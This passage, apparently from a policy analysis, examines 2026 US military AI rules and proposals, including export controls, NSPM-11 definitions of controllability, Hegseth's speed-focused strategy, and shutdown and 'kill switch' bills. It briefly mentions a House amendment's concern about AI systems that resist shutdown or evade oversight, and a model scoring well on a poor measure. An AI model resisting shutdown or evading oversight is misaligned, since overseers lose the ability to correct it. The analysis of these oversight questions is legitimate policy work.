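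The commission did not apply the Cold War model of arms treaties to autonomous weapons. It opposed a treaty banning them because it expected that any Chinese or Russian promises "likely would be empty ones". Klare saw a "distinct Cold War character" in the commission's draft report, mainly because the commissioners treated AI as the deciding factor in future wars and feared that China would overtake the United States.

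The government also restricted access to frontier models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order that month called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

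The evidence that officials had a nuclear comparison in mind here is weak. Restricting a dangerous technology and inspecting it before release resembles nuclear policy, but the United States has also used export controls on night-vision goggles and computer chips, and in the 1990s it restricted strong encryption software. Concern about hacking is at least as plausible a motive, since Michael was complaining in the same month about companies that released "cyber weapons".

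Early access could help government testers find emergent behaviour before a model reaches the public, depending on what they look for. Thirty days is enough to measure how well a model can break into computers, but it is a short time to learn how the model behaves in a team of agents or during a long task.

### Security rules

Congress included several AI requirements in the defence authorization act for 2026. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on AI security, covering threats such as tampered models and malicious inputs. Section 1513 requires physical and cyber security standards for companies that supply AI, which the Pentagon is to build on its existing cybersecurity rules for contractors. The case that these requirements came from cybersecurity is therefore very strong, although lawmakers hardly needed an analogy, since AI is software and can be stolen.

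Section 1533 goes further by creating a cross-department team to develop a common way of assessing AI models, including their performance and how well their developers have tested them. The Pentagon's routine checks could cover goal misspecification if the team asks what each model's training rewarded. But a model that does well on a poor measure will pass if the team mainly collects accuracy scores and security certificates.

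Congress also tightened the rules on weapons. *Notification of Waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* (section 1061) requires the defence secretary to notify Congress of waivers under the directive. This gives outsiders a check on the loophole that Human Rights Watch had criticised, but it adds nothing to the tests.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, is a stronger sign that officials think of AI safety as cybersecurity. It defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, the three classic aims of computer security. These mean keeping secrets, preventing unauthorised changes, and making sure a system works when people need it. As far as anyone knows, the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo met all three aims, so a system can apparently be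 secure under this definition and still give wrong answers.

The memorandum also gives the director of the National Security Agency, which specialises in codes and networks, a leading role in developing standard methods for testing AI. This may reflect the agency's expertise, its influence, or the assumption that testing AI mostly means securing it. The memorandum does cover accidents as well as attacks, and its definition of an incident includes technical malfunctions and unintentional loss of performance.

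Four other definitions read more like AI research than cybersecurity or weapons policy:

- *Reliability* means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- *Robustness* means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those the designers did not plan for.
- *Steerability* means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues "a given set of objectives".
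- *Controllability* means being able to monitor a system and its results, and to correct it.

Steerability comes closest to the question of whether AI does what people meant, but it can make a bad goal worse. A perfectly steerable target-spotting program would pursue its developers' score perfectly and still produce three false alarms for every real vehicle. The memorandum's idea of controllability is also narrow, because it does not require anyone to predict what a system will do before using it.

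One requirement in the memorandum came more from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic than from any comparison. It calls for contracts or other measures to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable a system that US forces depend on, or change it without the government's approval. Freedberg (2026) connects the requirement to the dispute in the title of *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Nguyen and Horowitz make the same connection in an assessment from the Council on Foreign Relations; Horowitz is the former official who handled the 2023 directive. Grouping suppliers with enemies resembles how security engineers plan for dishonest insiders, but the timing points to the dispute.

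### Rules for speed

Hegseth's strategy of 9 January 2026, issued by the Department of War (2026), uses the phrase "AI arms race" and refers repeatedly to a race. The orders that follow treat delay as the main danger:

- Suppliers must be able to get their latest models to US forces within 30 days of public release, and this is to be a "primary procurement criterion".
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements that are not in law.
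- Officials are to eliminate "blockers", which include authorities to operate, testing and certification.
- Project leaders must report how quickly they deploy AI, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use it and how it affects missions.
- All the department's AI contracts must allow any lawful use.

Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define "alignment". Researchers use the word for the match between an AI system's goals and what people want, and if Hegseth meant that, he knew of the problem and decided to accept it. But Pentagon officials also use it for agreement between offices, and the sentence appears in a passage about speeding up the bureaucracy.

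Jackie Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, argues that Hegseth assumes there is a race, never defends that claim, and derives his orders from it. The public text supports her, since it does not name China or compare its progress with America's, and officials who wanted to justify the pace would normally do both. A classified annex may contain evidence of a race.

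If Hegseth was thinking of the Cold War, he drew on only part of it. American leaders were also racing then, but they accepted the cost and delay of coded locks on nuclear weapons and strict limits on the risk of an accidental explosion. A strategy modelled on the whole history would have included similar safeguards for AI.

The 30-day target also makes it harder to learn how often a model fails, because the count of clean trials restarts with each version. If a supplier releases a new version every two months and analysts check 60 of the model's reports a week, they will have checked about 520 before the next version arrives. Even if they found no errors, they could conclude only that the error rate is probably below about 0.6 per cent. To show that it is below one in 1,000, they would need almost a year with the same model.

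Hegseth has a reasonable case for some of this. Slow approval can leave soldiers with software with known faults. The strategy calls for continuous field experiments with feedback "within days not years", and frequent trials with real users may reveal problems that a long test on a range would miss. But he asked for measures of speed, use and effect on missions, and did not include the rate of serious errors.

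Hegseth had begun cutting oversight before he adopted the strategy, so race language does not fully explain the policy. In May 2025 he ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink from 94 staff to 46, saying that some of its work was redundant. Under Directive 3000.09 that office oversees standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, approves test plans for major programmes, and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. It would also have much of the responsibility for any serious analysis of emergent behaviour. The cut affected testing of ships and aircraft as much as AI, so a general impatience with oversight explains it better than any view of what AI resembles. The arms race comparison probably did more to strengthen and justify that impatience than to create it.

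### What Congress has proposed

In the June memorandum, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The new version was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but the department does not appear to have published one. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that he was worried about haste and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

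Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, instead tried to write the 2023 directive into law through the 2027 defence bill, Small Wars Journal (2026) reported. This would protect it from the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive only requirements that are not in law. The directive is currently department policy, so officials can rewrite it without asking Congress.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the bill that includes rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the rules stress human judgment and responsibility but largely endorse lethal autonomous weapons and urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill would also restrict using AI to monitor or profile people in the United States, one of the two issues in the Anthropic dispute.

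Pentagon officials wrote the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" for weapons in 2012, and it recurs in these proposals. The Senate committee's bill includes it, and *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) uses it to describe a House bill from July. That bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), covers "artificial intelligence-enabled systems" as well as autonomous weapons, so a phrase from weapons policy is becoming a standard for military AI more widely. The phrase helps settle who is responsible, but it does not help a commander know whether a model's advice is sound.

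Other proposals use the vocabulary of AI safety. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June lists "loss of control" among its concerns, including systems that resist shutdown or evade oversight. Of all these texts, it refers most directly to AI acting against its operators' wishes, and it does not liken AI to a weapon, a warhead or a network. It was only a proposal, and listing a concern does not set a test that a supplier must pass.

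Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced a House bill, the "AI Kill Switch Act", in July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow down or shut off models that it considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to comply. The shutoff power loosely resembles the locks on nuclear weapons, but a serious hacking incident involving OpenAI's models, which the company had disclosed days earlier, explains the bill better than any analogy.

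A shutdown order works whatever caused the behaviour, provided somebody notices in time and the model is running where the company can reach it. It could not stop copies people had already downloaded. It would also conflict with Trump's June memorandum, because lawmakers want companies to be able to switch off their models, while the White House does not want any company to be able to switch off a model the military depends on. Congress would have to exempt military copies or decide who could give the order.

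The British Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules on dependable AI are broader than the American directive. They apply across defence, including to systems that are not part of a weapon, such as an intelligence chatbot, and require organisations to name senior people responsible for AI. British forces have not had to apply the rules at anything like the pace of the American campaign in Iran, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

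The table lists the American rules and proposals. The second column gives the comparison each most resembles and the strength of the evidence that this comparison influenced the drafters.

| Rule or proposal | Comparison and evidence of influence | What it requires | Does it address goal misspecification or emergent behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Earlier automated weapons: strong for the testing rules | Realistic tests for all covered weapons; senior review for some | Emergent behaviour by name; wrong goals only if they could cause unintended attacks |
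| AI principles (2020) | No clear comparison | Defined uses, and the ability to detect unintended consequences and deactivate a system | Both in general terms, without a test |
| Human in the loop for nuclear launch (2022) | Nuclear: strong, but the rule is about actual nuclear weapons | A person in critical steps of the decision | Neither, though it limits the harm |
| Testing office cuts (2025) | No clear comparison | About half the previous staff | Neither; fewer people to look for both |
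| Defence act for 2026, sections 1512 and 1513 | Cyber: strong | A security policy and standards for suppliers | Mostly neither |
| Defence act for 2026, section 1533 | Cyber and weapons testing: moderate | A common method for assessing models | Possibly both, depending on the method |
| Defence act for 2026, section 1061 | Earlier weapons rules: strong | Notice to Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09 | Neither |
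| AI strategy (January 2026) | Nuclear arms race: strong in wording, moderate as a cause | New models within 30 days; fewer barriers to fielding | Neither; less time to find both |
| Presidential memorandum (June 2026) | Cyber: strong for its definition of security | Steerable and controllable AI that no supplier can disable | Wrong goals in part, through steerability; emergent behaviour only through general testing and monitoring |
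| Export controls and early access (June 2026) | Nuclear or cyber: weak | Withdrawal of two models; voluntary access before release | Possibly both, if testers look for them |
| Senate defence bill for 2027 | Earlier weapons rules: strong in wording | Human judgment over lethal force and nuclear launch | Neither directly |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Nuclear locks: weak | The means to slow or shut down models on government orders | Both, but only after someone notices the behaviour |
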